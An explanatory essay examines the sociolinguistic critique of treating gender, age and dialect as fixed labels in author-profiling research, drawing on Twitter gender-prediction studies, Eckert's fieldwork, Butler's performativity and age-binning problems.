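# Gender, Age and Dialect as Fixed Categories in Language Technology: The Sociolinguistic Critique and the Errors That Follow

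## How language technology labels speakers, and what sociolinguists object to

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and it is used in translation programs, search engines, speech recognition and chatbots. Researchers in the field often want to check that a program works as well for women as for men, or to estimate the age of a product's reviewers from what they write. For this they need data on each person's gender, age group or dialect, and datasets usually hold a single value for each, picked from a short list. Each value is a recorded label, which may come from the person, a first name, a location or an annotator's judgment.

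Sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies across a society, has long used the same categories, but many sociolinguists object to storing them as fixed labels. In their view, gender, age and dialect are matters of degree, change with the situation, and are partly created by how people speak and write. If fixed labels leave out that much, models built on them should make errors in predictable places. That prediction could be wrong even if the sociolinguists are right about people, so the two claims need separate evidence.

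### The usual procedure

Recorded labels matter most directly in author profiling, the task of predicting a writer's traits from text. Suppose a researcher wants to predict gender from short posts. She collects posts from 100 people and, going by their user profiles, records 50 as women and 50 as men. She trains a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) on the posts of 80 of them, and it learns which words each group uses more often. She then tests it on the remaining 20 people. Its guess matches the profile for 15 of them, so she reports an accuracy of 75%.

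All five disagreements count as classifier errors. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded label, so the score cannot show whether that label is wrong, out of date or too coarse, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure (its construct validity).

*Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) labelled about 184,000 users by following links from their Twitter profiles to their blogs, where they had picked a gender from a drop-down menu. The paper treated predicting gender as "the obvious binary classification problem". The classifier's only input was whether each word, pair of words or run of up to five characters appeared anywhere in a user's text. Women made up 83% of the users who wrote "cute" and 32% of those whose tweets contained the string "Googl".

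Guessing "female" for everybody would have scored 54.9%. The classifier scored 67.8% with one tweet per person, 75.5% with all of a person's tweets, and 92.0% with tweets, screen name, full name and self-description together. The full name alone gave 89.1%, so most of the 92.0% reflects people's names rather than how they write.

Twitter users can change their names and descriptions, and Burger and colleagues kept every version they had sampled, but they gave each user only one gender label. To check these labels, they drew 1,000 users at random and looked for clear cues in the self-descriptions, such as "mother to 3 boys". They found cues for 150 users, 136 of whom had also chosen a gender on their blog, and the cue matched the choice in every case. This is good evidence that the labels match what people say about themselves. It is weaker evidence that two labels are enough, because nearly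 54,000 other users had left the gender field blank, and they may well include people whom neither option suited.

### Early author profiling

The first computational studies of this kind, in the early 2000s, used formal text. Shlomo Argamon, Moshe Koppel and colleagues worked on the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and found that men used more of the word classes that carry information, such as prepositions, while women used more of those that involve a reader, such as "I" and "you". Blogs then supplied large amounts of informal writing. Jonathan Schler and colleagues introduced a collection of blogs in 2006. Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus* lists its contents as 19,320 bloggers and over 140 million words, with one file per person and the blogger's gender, age, industry and star sign in the file name. The bloggers fall into three age groups,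 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. The corpus has nobody aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32, which ought to make the groups easier to tell apart than they would be among bloggers in general.

*Mining the Blogosphere* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2007) used the same material and reported that male and female bloggers differed mainly in how far their writing was directed outward or inward, as did older and younger bloggers. Its model identified gender with 80.5% accuracy. But a feature that marks both men and older people cannot by itself separate an older woman from a young man. *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey by Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015), warns that studying gender without controlling for age, or age without controlling for gender, can lead to misinterpretation.

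Researchers then turned to Twitter. In 2010 Rao and colleagues predicted users' gender with 68.7% accuracy from word sequences alone, and 72.3% after adding features suggested by sociolinguistics. They had found these users through connections to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products. In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) objected that this built assumptions about gender into the data before any analysis, since a sample of sorority members can only show how women of that kind write.

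The source of a label also introduces errors. Nguyen and colleagues sort the sources into users' own statements, annotators' judgments, and names. Users' statements are probably accurate but scarce; in one study, researchers could find an age for only 0.75% of Twitter users. Annotators' judgments are subject to their biases. Names cover more people, but labeling by name misclassifies a man whose name is more common among women. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) adds that people change their names and pronouns, so labels based on either can go out of date.

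Bamman and colleagues also inferred gender from names, matching those of 14,464 Twitter users against US Social Security records. Their classifier predicted gender with 88.0% accuracy. They built it partly to criticise such studies, which they thought tend to assume that word choice reflects "immutable and essential categories of people". They argued that accurate prediction gives a misleading picture of how language conveys identity, though they did not deny the correlations between word choice and gender.

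### From social groups to social meaning

That complaint draws on half a century of fieldwork, much of which began with the same sort of correlation that profiling relies on. Eckert's *Three Waves of Variation Study* (2012) divides this history into three overlapping approaches.

The first wave started with William Labov's 1966 study of New York's Lower East Side. Labov recorded interviews and counted variants, such as how often a speaker pronounced the "th" of "thing" as a "t". Speakers of higher social class used the "t" less often, and researchers found similar class patterns in Britain, Panama and Iran. Labov's counts also showed that each speaker used the "t" more in casual talk than in formal talk or reading aloud. First-wave researchers attributed this to how much attention people paid to their speech. They held that everyone has a vernacular, a way of speaking acquired early and produced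 without thought, which people correct when they are being careful. The data therefore included variation within each speaker from the start, but the theory gave it little social significance. Eckert writes that in later surveys, which filled quotas by class, sex and age, speakers came to look like "bundles of demographic characteristics".

Second-wave researchers lived among the people they studied and looked for the groups that mattered locally. In high schools around Detroit, Eckert found two opposed groups. "Jocks" were bound for college and built their lives around school activities; "burnouts" rejected school as the centre of their social lives and turned to the neighbourhood and the city. Three sound changes were spreading outward from Detroit, and a teenager's use of them correlated with being a jock or a burnout, not with the parents' class. This is hard to reconcile with the idea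 that childhood fixes a person's speech. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), which retells this history for NLP researchers, points out that second-wave work still treated the groups themselves as static.

Third-wave researchers asked instead what speakers do with variants. Their central idea is social meaning, which is what a way of speaking suggests about the speaker to a given audience, for example that the speaker is educated, relaxed or local. The usual example is the ending of "walking", which many English speakers sometimes pronounce "walkin'". In an experiment by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler, listeners associated "-ing" with education, intelligence and formality, and "-in'" with the lack of them. But their impressions also depended on where they thought the speaker came from. A southerner who said "-ing" struck them as pretentious, and a northerner who said "-in'" seemed to be trying to sound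 folksy. Scott Kiesling found that members of an American college fraternity used "-in'" to sound powerful, drawing on its association with working-class toughness. Eckert calls such a set of related meanings an indexical field, and which one comes across depends on the context. A program that counts "-in'" gets the same number whichever of these meanings the speaker conveys.

*Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes variation in the third wave as deliberate stylistic practice. Bucholtz and Hall's *Identity and interaction* (2005) is more careful about intention. It treats identity as the product of linguistic practice rather than its source, a position close to Judith Butler's view that repeated acts, including speech, produce gender. But it describes identity as only partly intentional, and also shaped by habit, negotiation with other people, others' perceptions and wider ideologies.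 It keeps demographic categories, alongside temporary roles in a conversation and positions that exist only in one community. Its claim that linguistic practice produces identity is easier to test in a more modest form, that speech is one of several things that make a category.

Some NLP researchers have taken up these ideas and still compare groups. *Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (2025) cites the third wave, then holds the topic constant and compares how demographic groups talk about it. This is consistent, because averages can differ between groups even when the members of each group vary a good deal.

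### Three separate claims

The critique contains three claims, each of which can be true where the other two are false. People often reduce them to the remark that identity is fluid.

One claim is that the categories are not discrete. A discrete category is one of a short list of classes, with no degrees between them and no one in two at once. In the Detroit area, Eckert reports that the use of urban variants falls with distance from the city, though local people talk of an opposition between "urban" and "suburban". Distance has no natural break, so any two-way label for where a person grew up divides a continuum. This category is graded, but it is also static and not performed, because where someone grew up does not change afterwards and does not depend on how she talks. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) raises a similar objection about languages and dialects, arguing that NLP treats them as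 containers with clear edges although their boundaries depend on the criteria people choose.

Another claim is that a person's category can change with time, audience or topic. In a village in the Spanish Pyrenees, the linguist Jonathan Holmquist found people moving from herding in the mountains to dairy farming and, among the young, to work in a nearby factory. Their speech came closer to standard Castilian along the way. Whether someone works at the factory does not depend on how they speak, but the label "herder" still becomes false when a herder takes a job there.

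The remaining claim is that people partly perform the categories, meaning that their speech helps create the group a label names. Qing Zhang compared managers at foreign-owned and state-owned financial firms in Beijing. The managers at foreign firms had adopted full tone, a feature of Hong Kong and Taiwan Mandarin that never appeared among the state managers. They also avoided some well-known Beijing pronunciations. Eckert reads this as the managers at foreign firms making themselves cosmopolitan and the state managers local. The division between employers is sharp and, for the purposes of the study, stable. This case is less pure than the other two because a manager can change firms and the amount of full tone varies, but the performance does not depend on either fact.

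These claims call for different changes to a dataset. Storing distance in miles would remove the arbitrary boundary in Detroit, and dating the label would help with the herder, but neither change would fix the other problem. Nor would either help in Beijing, where the speech a classifier uses to identify cosmopolitan managers is part of what makes them cosmopolitan.

### The argument, and what would count against it

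To get from these claims to an expectation about model errors takes several steps:

1. People's language follows their social practice: what they do, with whom, and how they want to come across.
2. Practice varies among the members of a group, and within one person from one situation to the next.
3. The recorded label does not vary with it.
4. So a model trained on recorded labels makes its errors on people whose practice departs from their group's typical pattern.

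In the first-wave view of the vernacular, speech settles in childhood and stays the same whatever people do later. If that were true, the idea that language follows practice would be false. The idea would also be weakened if knowing someone's practice added nothing to knowing their category. Emma Moore observed a group of rebellious girls at a school in Bolton, England, over a year in which several of them broke away into a wilder set. The breakaway girls' use of nonstandard "were", as in "I were drunk", rose from 25% to 48%, while the others' hardly changed. In the Detroit schools, whether a teenager went cruising in the city predicted urban pronunciation better than whether they were a jock, a burnout or neither. Group membership was still statistically significant, so practice explained more than the category did but didn't replace it.

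Variation within groups is easy to document. Only about half the students in those schools called themselves jocks or burnouts; the rest placed themselves somewhere in between. A small cluster of burnout girls used vernacular forms the most, more than any of the boys. For variation within a person, Eckert cites Robert Podesva's recordings of Heath, a medical student. In the clinic, Heath pronounced more of his "t"s with an audible release. At a barbecue with friends, he released fewer but with longer bursts, which Podesva interpreted as a parody of a fussy schoolteacher. Heath changed how he presented himself while his category, medical student, stayed the same.

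Evidence that such shifts are small compared with the differences between groups would count against the premise, but one student's speech cannot show whether they are. Bursts of air also don't appear in tweets. Some spoken variation does carry over into writing. Nguyen and colleagues report that Twitter users who write "jus" for "just" do so less often when the next word starts with a vowel, much as in speech. How much of a person's range appears in text still has to be measured.

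The datasets described above are built so that each person's label stays fixed. The argument would not apply to a corpus in which people were asked again after some years, or one that stored several labels for each person. It might also not apply to a corpus that covers a short period. Bamman and colleagues gathered their tweets over six months, and few people's gender labels are likely to have gone out of date in that time. A person's audience, however, can change at any moment.

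Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the classifier has learned the group's typical pattern and departures from that pattern show up in the words it counts. What kind of error the classifier makes is a further question.

### Systematic and random error

Random error comes from chance, such as which few posts a person happened to write that week, and it tends to cancel as data accumulate. Systematic error falls predictably on certain people or texts and does not average out. The classifier described earlier is right three times in four. If its errors are random and independent, a researcher can run it on five separate batches of each person's posts and take the majority result, which will be right about 90% of the time. If it always misclassifies the same quarter of people, the majority result will be right 75% of the time, however many batches she adds. If the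 argument is right, the errors will follow this second pattern, and it will be possible to predict which people the classifier gets wrong.

Part of the error in early profiling was evidently random. Burger and colleagues had an average of 22 tweets per user, and their accuracy rose with the number available. Bamman and colleagues had roughly 640 per user and scored 88.0% from words alone, against 75.5% for Burger and colleagues. More text probably explains part of that difference, but the samples and labels also differ. Some of the error was not random, however. Burger's classifier got only 77.9% right from tweets even on the users it had trained on. Either the texts do not separate into two groups, or a simple count of which strings are present cannot separate them.

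Looking at who gets misclassified tests the argument more directly. Bamman and colleagues found that misclassified users had significantly fewer connections to people of their own gender, and that the link between friendship networks and gendered word use held after controlling for the author's gender. The errors are therefore systematic, and in the direction the argument predicts.

Mislabelling could also produce this result. If the name records mark a woman as a man, her words will look unusual for a man, and if she mostly talks to other women, her circle of friends will too. She would fit the reported pattern even though she writes as other women do. There cannot be many such users, since 95% of the users had names at least 85% tied to one gender, and for the median user the figure was 99.6%. But only about one in eight users were misclassified, so even a low rate of mislabelling could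 account for a noticeable share of those errors. Asking the misclassified users their gender would separate the two explanations.

Programs can also make systematic errors without labelling speakers. Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard found that programs which tag words as nouns, verbs and so on do better on text by older authors when trained on standard collections such as the *Wall Street Journal*. These taggers need no record of anyone's age. They make more errors on younger writers' text because the training text came from a narrow set of people, and describing age in more detail would not by itself correct those errors.

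## Gender as something people do with language

The hardest part of the sociolinguistic critique to test is the claim that people partly perform the categories they belong to. The best-known version is the American philosopher Judith Butler's idea of gender performativity. Butler was writing about how people live, mostly about bodies and gestures, so applying the idea to the words in a dataset takes some work.

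### What Butler means by performativity

Butler (1988), in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, argued that the way people walk, dress and talk creates their gender, rather than expressing one they already have, as most people think. Butler called gender "an identity instituted through a stylized repetition of acts", and in *Gender Trouble* (1990) stated more bluntly that there is "no gender identity behind the expressions of gender". This matters to anyone who checks labels, because if no identity exists before the acts, there is nothing to measure an act against, and no way of doing gender can be true or false.

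Butler denies that people choose their gender as an actor chooses a part, though the word "performance" suggests it. In the 1988 essay, Butler compares gender to a script. A script outlasts the actors who use it, but it needs actors, and they can interpret it differently. People likewise inherit ideas of how women and men behave. They can vary these ideas, but nobody starts from nothing, and other people punish those who stray too far. Butler observes that a cross-dressed performer may win applause on stage but meet with rage or violence when sitting next to someone on a bus.

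In a preface added to *Gender Trouble* in 1999, Butler described performativity as a repetition and a ritual rather than a single act, but denied that such acts produce all of a person's inner life. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of gendered words in fiction, quotes Butler's 1993 phrase "reiterative and citational practice". Each act works because it repeats earlier ones that people recognise. A woman who signs off with "xoxo", for example, draws on an existing link between written kisses and women.

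Performativity is a theory of how gender comes about, but it is easy to confuse with terms for a person's attributes. The US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a cluster of anatomical and physiological traits, such as chromosomes and hormones. It defines gender identity as a core element of a person's individual identity, and gender expression as how a person signals their gender through behaviour and appearance. Researchers could ask about any of these in a survey, but not about performativity. The theory also conflicts with the report's definition of expression, which implies that people already have a gender to signal.

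Performativity differs from the view that society makes people masculine or feminine. Simone de Beauvoir wrote that one is not born, but becomes, a woman. Butler takes this to be about acts that people keep repeating, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* describes another reading, in which girls learn feminine behaviour as they grow up. Nancy Chodorow traced the process back to infancy. She argued that women do most of the care of small children and that mothers unconsciously encourage sons more than daughters to separate from them, which gives sons and daughters different personalities. A personality formed this way has a social origin but could still last for life. A fixed label might then suit most people well, because social construction undermines fixed labels only if it is still going on.

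### What each view predicts about text

If gender is a fixed trait that shapes how people write, then each word is a clue to that trait. The same words should distinguish women from men whatever else is true of them, and people who write unlike the rest of their group should do so for reasons unrelated to gender. Once a researcher knows that an author is a woman, knowing the gender of her friends should not help predict how she writes. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as P(words, friends | gender) = P(words | gender) × P(friends | gender).

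If people produce gender by adopting recognisable styles, there should be several feminine and several masculine styles. A word that women use often on average might be rare in a style used mostly by women. People who write unlike others of their gender should do so in coherent ways that are connected to the people they associate with.

These predictions distinguish the performance view only from the simplest trait view. Someone who thinks gender, age and occupation are all fixed traits would also expect several feminine styles, since a student and a retired accountant have different things to write about. Researchers cannot use text to test Butler's strongest claim, because a woman who expresses an inner identity and a woman whose identity consists of what she does could write the same tweets.

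### Styles among 14,464 Twitter users

Bamman and colleagues looked for such styles in 9.2 million public tweets that 14,464 people in the United States posted in the first half of 2011. To leave out celebrities and companies, they kept only users with between four and 100 friends, and counted two people as friends if each had addressed the other, at least two weeks apart. They inferred gender from name records that list only two genders, so non-binary users were assigned one or the other.

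The study began with the usual procedure, training a classifier to predict gender from the 10,000 most frequent words, emoticons and punctuation marks. It reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 56% for guessing "male" every time. Women used more emoticons, abbreviations such as "omg" and lengthened words such as "yesss". Men used more numbers, swear words and names of teams and products.

Summaries of these lists soon become inconsistent. If "yesss" makes women's writing more expressive, men's swearing should count as expressive too. A preference for standard language could explain why women swear less, but it doesn't fit with their writing "lol" more often.

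The researchers then grouped the authors by vocabulary alone, without regard to gender. A program assigned each author at random to one of 20 clusters, calculated the average word use in each cluster, and moved every author to the cluster with the nearest average. It repeated the last two steps until the clusters stopped changing. The result depends on the random start, so they ran the program 25 times and kept the result that fitted best. They also dropped some men at random so that there were equal numbers of women and men.

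The researchers left out three clusters that had fewer than 100 authors. Fourteen of the remaining 17 were at least 60% female or at least 60% male. The program had no information about gender, so this is good evidence that gender and style are connected. But the connection takes several forms. The table gives rates per 100 words for six of the clusters, with descriptions based on their most typical words.

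| Group | Women | Dictionary words | Emoticons and abbreviations | Swear and taboo words | Names of people, teams and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 74.2 | 4.28 | 0.47 | 1.94 |
| All men | 0% | 74.9 | 2.99 | 0.69 | 2.51 |
| Recipes, fabric, blogging | 90% | 75.6 | 3.27 | 0.14 | 1.66 |
| Television and film awards | 63% | 77.1 | 1.84 | 0.52 | 2.02 |
| Slang, some of it African-American English | 26% | 69.0 | 5.95 | 2.32 | 2.01 |
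| Sport and hip-hop | 19% | 77.5 | 2.75 | 0.82 | 2.84 |
| Software | 15% | 77.7 | 1.51 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| Sport | 11% | 75.9 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 3.78 |

Women overall use slightly fewer dictionary words than men, but the cluster that is 90% female uses more of them than men do. Its most typical word is "hubs", short for husband, and Bamman and colleagues suggest that its members may be older. The slang cluster is 74% male, yet it uses the fewest dictionary words of any cluster. Two clusters that write about sport are both more than 80% male, but one swears over twice as much as the other.

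The reversal in dictionary words is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall gap between women and men is only 0.7 words in 100, so a cluster can easily reverse it. The program also groups people by vocabulary, which guarantees that the clusters will differ in vocabulary. Emoticons and abbreviations are better evidence, because women use about 40% more of them than men, yet the television cluster, which is mostly female, uses fewer than the average man. Men swear more than women overall, but the software cluster, which is 85% male, swears less than the average woman.

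No cluster consisted entirely of one gender. The researchers counted 1,242 men in clusters dominated by women and 1,052 women in clusters dominated by men, together about 18% of the people in the 17 clusters. Women in the clusters about sport, politics and technology mentioned names about as often as everyone else there, and well above the average for men. How often people mention names therefore seems to depend on the subject, and more men than women in this sample wrote about subjects full of names. Susan Herring and John Paolillo had similarly found that gender differences in certain word classes in blogs disappeared within each genre.

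Eckert points out in *Coding for Gender and Sexuality* that upper-middle-class women tend to speak in a more standard way than men of their class, while working-class women tend to speak in a less standard way than working-class men. A single average for women would hide both differences.

This is strong evidence against one female style and one male style, but much weaker evidence against fixed traits in general. Bamman and colleagues remark that nearly every cluster "seems to tell a demographic story", and a dataset that also recorded age, ethnicity and occupation might account for many of the clusters without treating any of these traits as a performance.

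### Friends, and the effect of wrong labels

In the friendship data, 63% of friendships were between people of the same gender. The researchers tested whether authors' language and friendships were linked only through gender. For each author, they compared the share of friends of the author's own gender with how strongly the classifier associated the author's writing with that gender. If gender were the only link, the correlation would be zero among women and among men. It was .38 for women and .33 for men.

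These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that friends' gender goes with about 14% of the variation in women's scores and 11% in men's. The differences at the extremes are still large. On average, 58% of a woman's friends were women, but the average was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing the classifier rated most typically female and 40% for the least typical tenth. Men's friends were 67% male on average, with 78% for the most typically male tenth and 49% for the least typical.

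Wrong labels could create part of this pattern, and could also explain some of the misclassified users. If enough women were recorded as men, a correlation would appear among the recorded men even if there were none among the correctly labeled men.

Most of the names, however, are used almost entirely by one gender. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the name records, fewer than one label in ten would be wrong, and the real rate is probably much lower. These estimates assume that people use their own first names on Twitter, which the researchers accept is not always true.

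If mislabelling were the only cause of the correlation among women, the correctly labelled women in the least typical tenth would still have circles that were about 58% female, and the mislabelled men would have circles that were about 33% female, like other men. Roughly seven in ten of that group would have to be mislabelled men to bring its average down to 40%. Those men would make up about 7% of all the recorded women, which is high for names this reliable, though not impossible.

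Mislabelling cannot explain the result at the other extreme, where women with the most typically female writing had circles of friends that were 77% female. Removing every man mislabelled as a woman from the sample would raise the average for women from 58% to only about 60%. Wrong labels may therefore add to the correlation but are unlikely to be its main source. Wrong labels among the friends, if they fall at random, would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

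Conditional independence therefore fails, and so does the simplest trait view. Bamman and colleagues explain the correlation by saying that people adjust their language to their audience, and that both language and friendships reflect a person's stance towards mainstream gender norms. But shared interests would also produce this correlation. A woman who works in software will write about software and know many men, whether or not she changes how she writes for them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare what the same woman writes to different friends. This study combined each person's tweets into one set of word counts, so it cannot show anyone changing style, the most distinctive prediction of the performative view.

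The friendship data also did little to improve prediction. When the classifier had no text, adding the gender of a person's friends raised accuracy from 56% to 63%. Once it had 1,000 words from each author, adding the friends' gender made no visible difference.

### High accuracy and fixed categories

Bamman and colleagues argue that a study which starts with two gender categories can never show that two are too few. They call such research a "house of mirrors", because it can only produce support for the opposition it assumes. They therefore do not take the 88% accuracy of predicting gender from word counts as evidence for fixed categories, even though it seems to suggest that women share a single style. They allow that such research may be adequate if the goal is simply to predict gender.

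The reply is right that the researchers built two categories into the study, but it goes too far, because that choice did not determine the classifier's accuracy. If word choice were unrelated to recorded gender, the classifier would have scored close to 56%.

A stronger reply is that a classifier can predict gender accurately even when people of the same gender share no common style. Suppose that half the women in a sample write about recipes and the other half use a lot of emoticons, while half the men write about software and half about hockey. A classifier that learns all four patterns will identify nearly everyone's gender, even though the women share no style.

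The clusters show roughly how far this explains the real result. Guessing that each person belongs to the majority gender of their cluster would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The styles therefore carry a good deal of the information, but the classifier is more accurate still, so it must also be using differences that the clusters miss. Some of these could be narrower styles, such as those of particular hobbies, and others could be habits that women share whatever they write about, as a trait view would predict. The published figures do not separate the two.

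Eckert, whose fieldwork did much to inspire the critique, accepts binary labels more readily than many people who cite her. She writes that sorting speakers into male and female "gets us pretty far", and advises continuing to do so in large collections of speech for now. Her reason is that speech reflects social categories mostly indirectly, through qualities and attitudes that matter in people's lives, which she does not think anyone can yet record meaningfully for thousands of speakers.

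### Language models asked to perform gender

When a woman writes in a recognisably feminine way, it is hard to know how much her style depends on her identity. A language model generates text from patterns in existing writing, but it has no body and has never lived as a woman or a man, so researchers can use it to study the style alone. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, used Butler's ideas to examine how models associate words for gender with words for sex. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, then studied what people perceive in text that a model generates to sound masculine or feminine.

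In October 2026, 1,060 adults in the United States each had five three-minute text conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. They were told they were talking to an AI. Before each conversation, the researchers gave the model a number from 0 (very masculine language) to 6 (very feminine language), with 3 meaning neither. They gave it no examples of such language and told it not to state a gender. They also assigned a topic at random (commuting, relationships, sport or none). Afterwards, the participant rated the model on the same seven-point scale.

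The average rating rose at every step, from 1.76 for "very masculine" through 1.98, 2.27, 2.73, 3.52 and 3.88 to 4.27 for "very feminine". So a bare number was enough to produce differences that people noticed. But the averages cover only 2.5 of the six points on the scale, and ratings of conversations with the same instruction varied widely (standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.5). Fadaei and colleagues cannot say whether most people saw only mild masculinity or femininity, or whether their disagreements averaged out. Some participants also seemed reluctant to rely on stereotypes.

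The 2.73 rating is for models that the researchers had told to sound "neither masculine nor feminine", so it does not measure how the models sound by default. It is slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, by about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Women rated these conversations as slightly more masculine than men did, although that difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

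Participants' written explanations show that they judged how masculine or feminine a model seemed by both its style and its subject matter. Models with feminine instructions wrote longer replies that included "aww" and "sweetie", while those with masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct ones. When the instruction was masculine, participants found conversations about sport the most masculine and those about relationships the least. One participant placed a model with the "very feminine" instruction just on the masculine side of the scale because it knew about mixed martial arts and came across "like my husband or brother". Another took football as a sign of masculinity, then had doubts because she was a woman and had watched a game the day before.

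The experiment shows that readers can recognise a gendered style in text whose author has no gender. At first sight, this clearly illustrates Butler's theory in *Gender Trouble*, which borrows from Nietzsche the idea that there is no doer behind the deed.

The experiment does not rule out fixed traits, though. The models learned from text by women and men, and a program could copy differences in their writing even if a fixed trait caused them. The experiment refutes only the assumption that feminine writing must come from a woman. Author profiling does not depend on that assumption, since it relies on probabilities, but a profiling program would be wrong to assign a gender to the author of these chats.

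The conversations also lack most of what Butler thinks makes gender real. They were short, and the model kept no memory from one to the next, so nothing built up through repetition. Nobody punished a model for getting its gender wrong. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and 90% still said so at the end. In Butler's terms, this is closer to the theatre, where the audience can say that it is only an act, than to the bus. A model rated 6 did not become a woman, and Butler's theory does not imply that it would.

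The theory's idea that performances work by repeating what an audience already recognises does carry over. How much that depends on the audience is still unclear, because each participant rated a different conversation and the wide spread of ratings therefore mixes differences between readers with differences between texts. Showing the same transcript to many readers would separate these two sources of variation, as researchers in the Netherlands have done with tweets in an online guessing game.

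## Age as years lived, bodily maturity and stage of life

Age in years affects how people write only indirectly, through circumstances that tend to come with it, such as homework, a job or grandchildren, and these come at different times for different people. Age still seems the least disputable of the three categories, because a date of birth determines it and the way a person writes doesn't change it.

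### Three senses of age

Eckert distinguished three kinds of age in a 1997 chapter on age as a sociolinguistic variable. As Nguyen and colleagues' survey summarises them, chronological age is the number of years since birth, biological age is physical maturity, and social age depends on life events. *Emerging Adulthood in Sociolinguistics* (Bigham 2012) quotes Eckert's general definition of age as "a person's place at a given time in relation to the social order".

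Two 19-year-old women can differ in social age. One may have a full-time job and a two-year-old son, while the other is in her first year at university and spends the holidays with her parents. Their chronological age is the same and their biological age about the same, but the mother may have more in common with a 27-year-old who also has a small child. Two 13-year-old boys can differ in biological age if one boy's voice has broken and the other's hasn't. That difference would be obvious in a recording but would hardly show in a text message, so studies of writing mostly deal with chronological and social age.

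Hejná and Jespersen, in *The coming of age*, observe that the vast majority of experimental studies of language variation use date of birth to represent years lived, bodily maturity and stage of life. This is a reasonable shortcut for children, who mostly start school at about the same age. After they leave school, their lives diverge, and date of birth becomes a weaker guide to how they spend their days.

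Chronological age is continuous and it changes, so two of the three claims in the critique apply to it. Both problems are easy to fix because everyone ages at the same rate. A researcher who stores dates of birth and dates of writing can calculate the author's age for any text. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé (2011) did something similar in *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression*. They used posts from a breast cancer forum covering more than eight years, and treated each year of a person's posts as a separate document with its own age.

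Social age, or stage of life, does not follow a fixed schedule. Someone can be a student and a parent at once, and can leave school and later return. The way people speak also contributes to their social age, as it did for the jocks and burnouts Eckert studied.

### Age grading and generational change

Data from a single moment can show that young and old people write differently, but not why. Nguyen and colleagues' survey gives the example of younger Twitter users writing more smileys than older ones. Perhaps people use fewer as they get older, which linguists call age grading, or perhaps people keep the habits they grew up with and the younger generation has different ones, which is generational change.

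Suppose that in 2013, people aged 20 put smileys in 30% of their tweets and people aged 40 in 10%. If the cause is age grading, the 20-year-olds will drop to 10% by 2033, when they are 40. If it is generational change, they will still be at 30%. The 2013 data fit both explanations equally well, because everyone who was 20 that year was born in about 1993. For the same reason, a model that predicts either age or year of birth within one year's data also predicts the other.

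A model trained on these tweets will predict that people who write a lot of smileys are about 20. If the pattern reflects age grading, that prediction will still be good in 2033. If it reflects generational change, the model will systematically classify the 40-year-olds of 2033 as 20-year-olds, even though every age label was correct when it was recorded.

A second round of data narrows the possibilities but does not always settle the question. If the 40-year-olds of 2033 do use smileys in 30% of their tweets, they may have kept their old habit, or they may have been cutting down while smileys became more popular with people of all ages.

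Nguyen, Smith and Rosé thought their own results were less likely to reflect differences between generations, because all their texts dated from 2002 to 2011. A short period limits how much the culture can change between the first text and the last, but it also ties age more closely to year of birth, and their writers ranged in age from 13 to 88. If the oldest writers wrote differently because they grew up without the internet, the difference would look like an effect of being old in these data.

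### Bins and their edges

Most programs that predict age sort people into a few age groups. Nguyen and colleagues' survey lists studies that drew a boundary at 18, at 30 or at 40, and one with boundaries at both 20 and 40. Researchers have often picked the boundaries to suit the ages in their data, so their results are hard to compare.

An invented example shows what boundaries do. A program's age estimates are off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 years, each equally often. A researcher tests it on people aged 13 to 27, with the same number at every age, and sorts both the true ages and the estimates into the bins 13–17, 18–22 and 23–27. Around the first boundary, the program picks the wrong bin this often:

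| True age | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bin | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The program estimates age equally well at every age and scores 84% overall, but all its recorded errors involve people within two years of a boundary between age bins. Bins also distort the size of errors. With the bins 18–24 and 25–34, mistaking a 24-year-old for 25 counts as wrong, though the estimate is only one year off, while mistaking a 25-year-old for 34 counts as correct, though it is nine years off.

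Now the researcher drops everyone aged 18 to 22 and has the program choose whichever remaining group is nearer to its estimate. Its highest estimate for a 17-year-old is 19, which is closer to 17 than to 23. The score rises from 84% to 100%, although the estimates have not improved.

The Blog Authorship Corpus has gaps of this kind between its three age groups. According to Nguyen and colleagues' survey, the researchers removed the ages in between to simplify the task. The survey also cites two studies that tried different groupings, and both got better results when the groups were further apart.

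Schler and colleagues identified bloggers' age groups correctly about 75% of the time. Always guessing the youngest group, in which Bar-Ilan University lists 8,240 bloggers, would be right 43% of the time. But the 75% figure excludes people such as 20-year-olds, who belong to none of the age groups and would be the hardest to place.

*Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which ten teams predicted age and gender from the same texts. The previous year's contest had used three age groups with gaps between them, and this one used five adjoining groups: 18–24, 25–34, 35–49, 50–64 and 65 or over. The organisers also measured how many groups away each wrong answer was, so taking a 20-year-old for 70 counted as worse than taking her for 30, but a one-year mistake across a boundary still counted for more than a nine-year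 mistake within a group.

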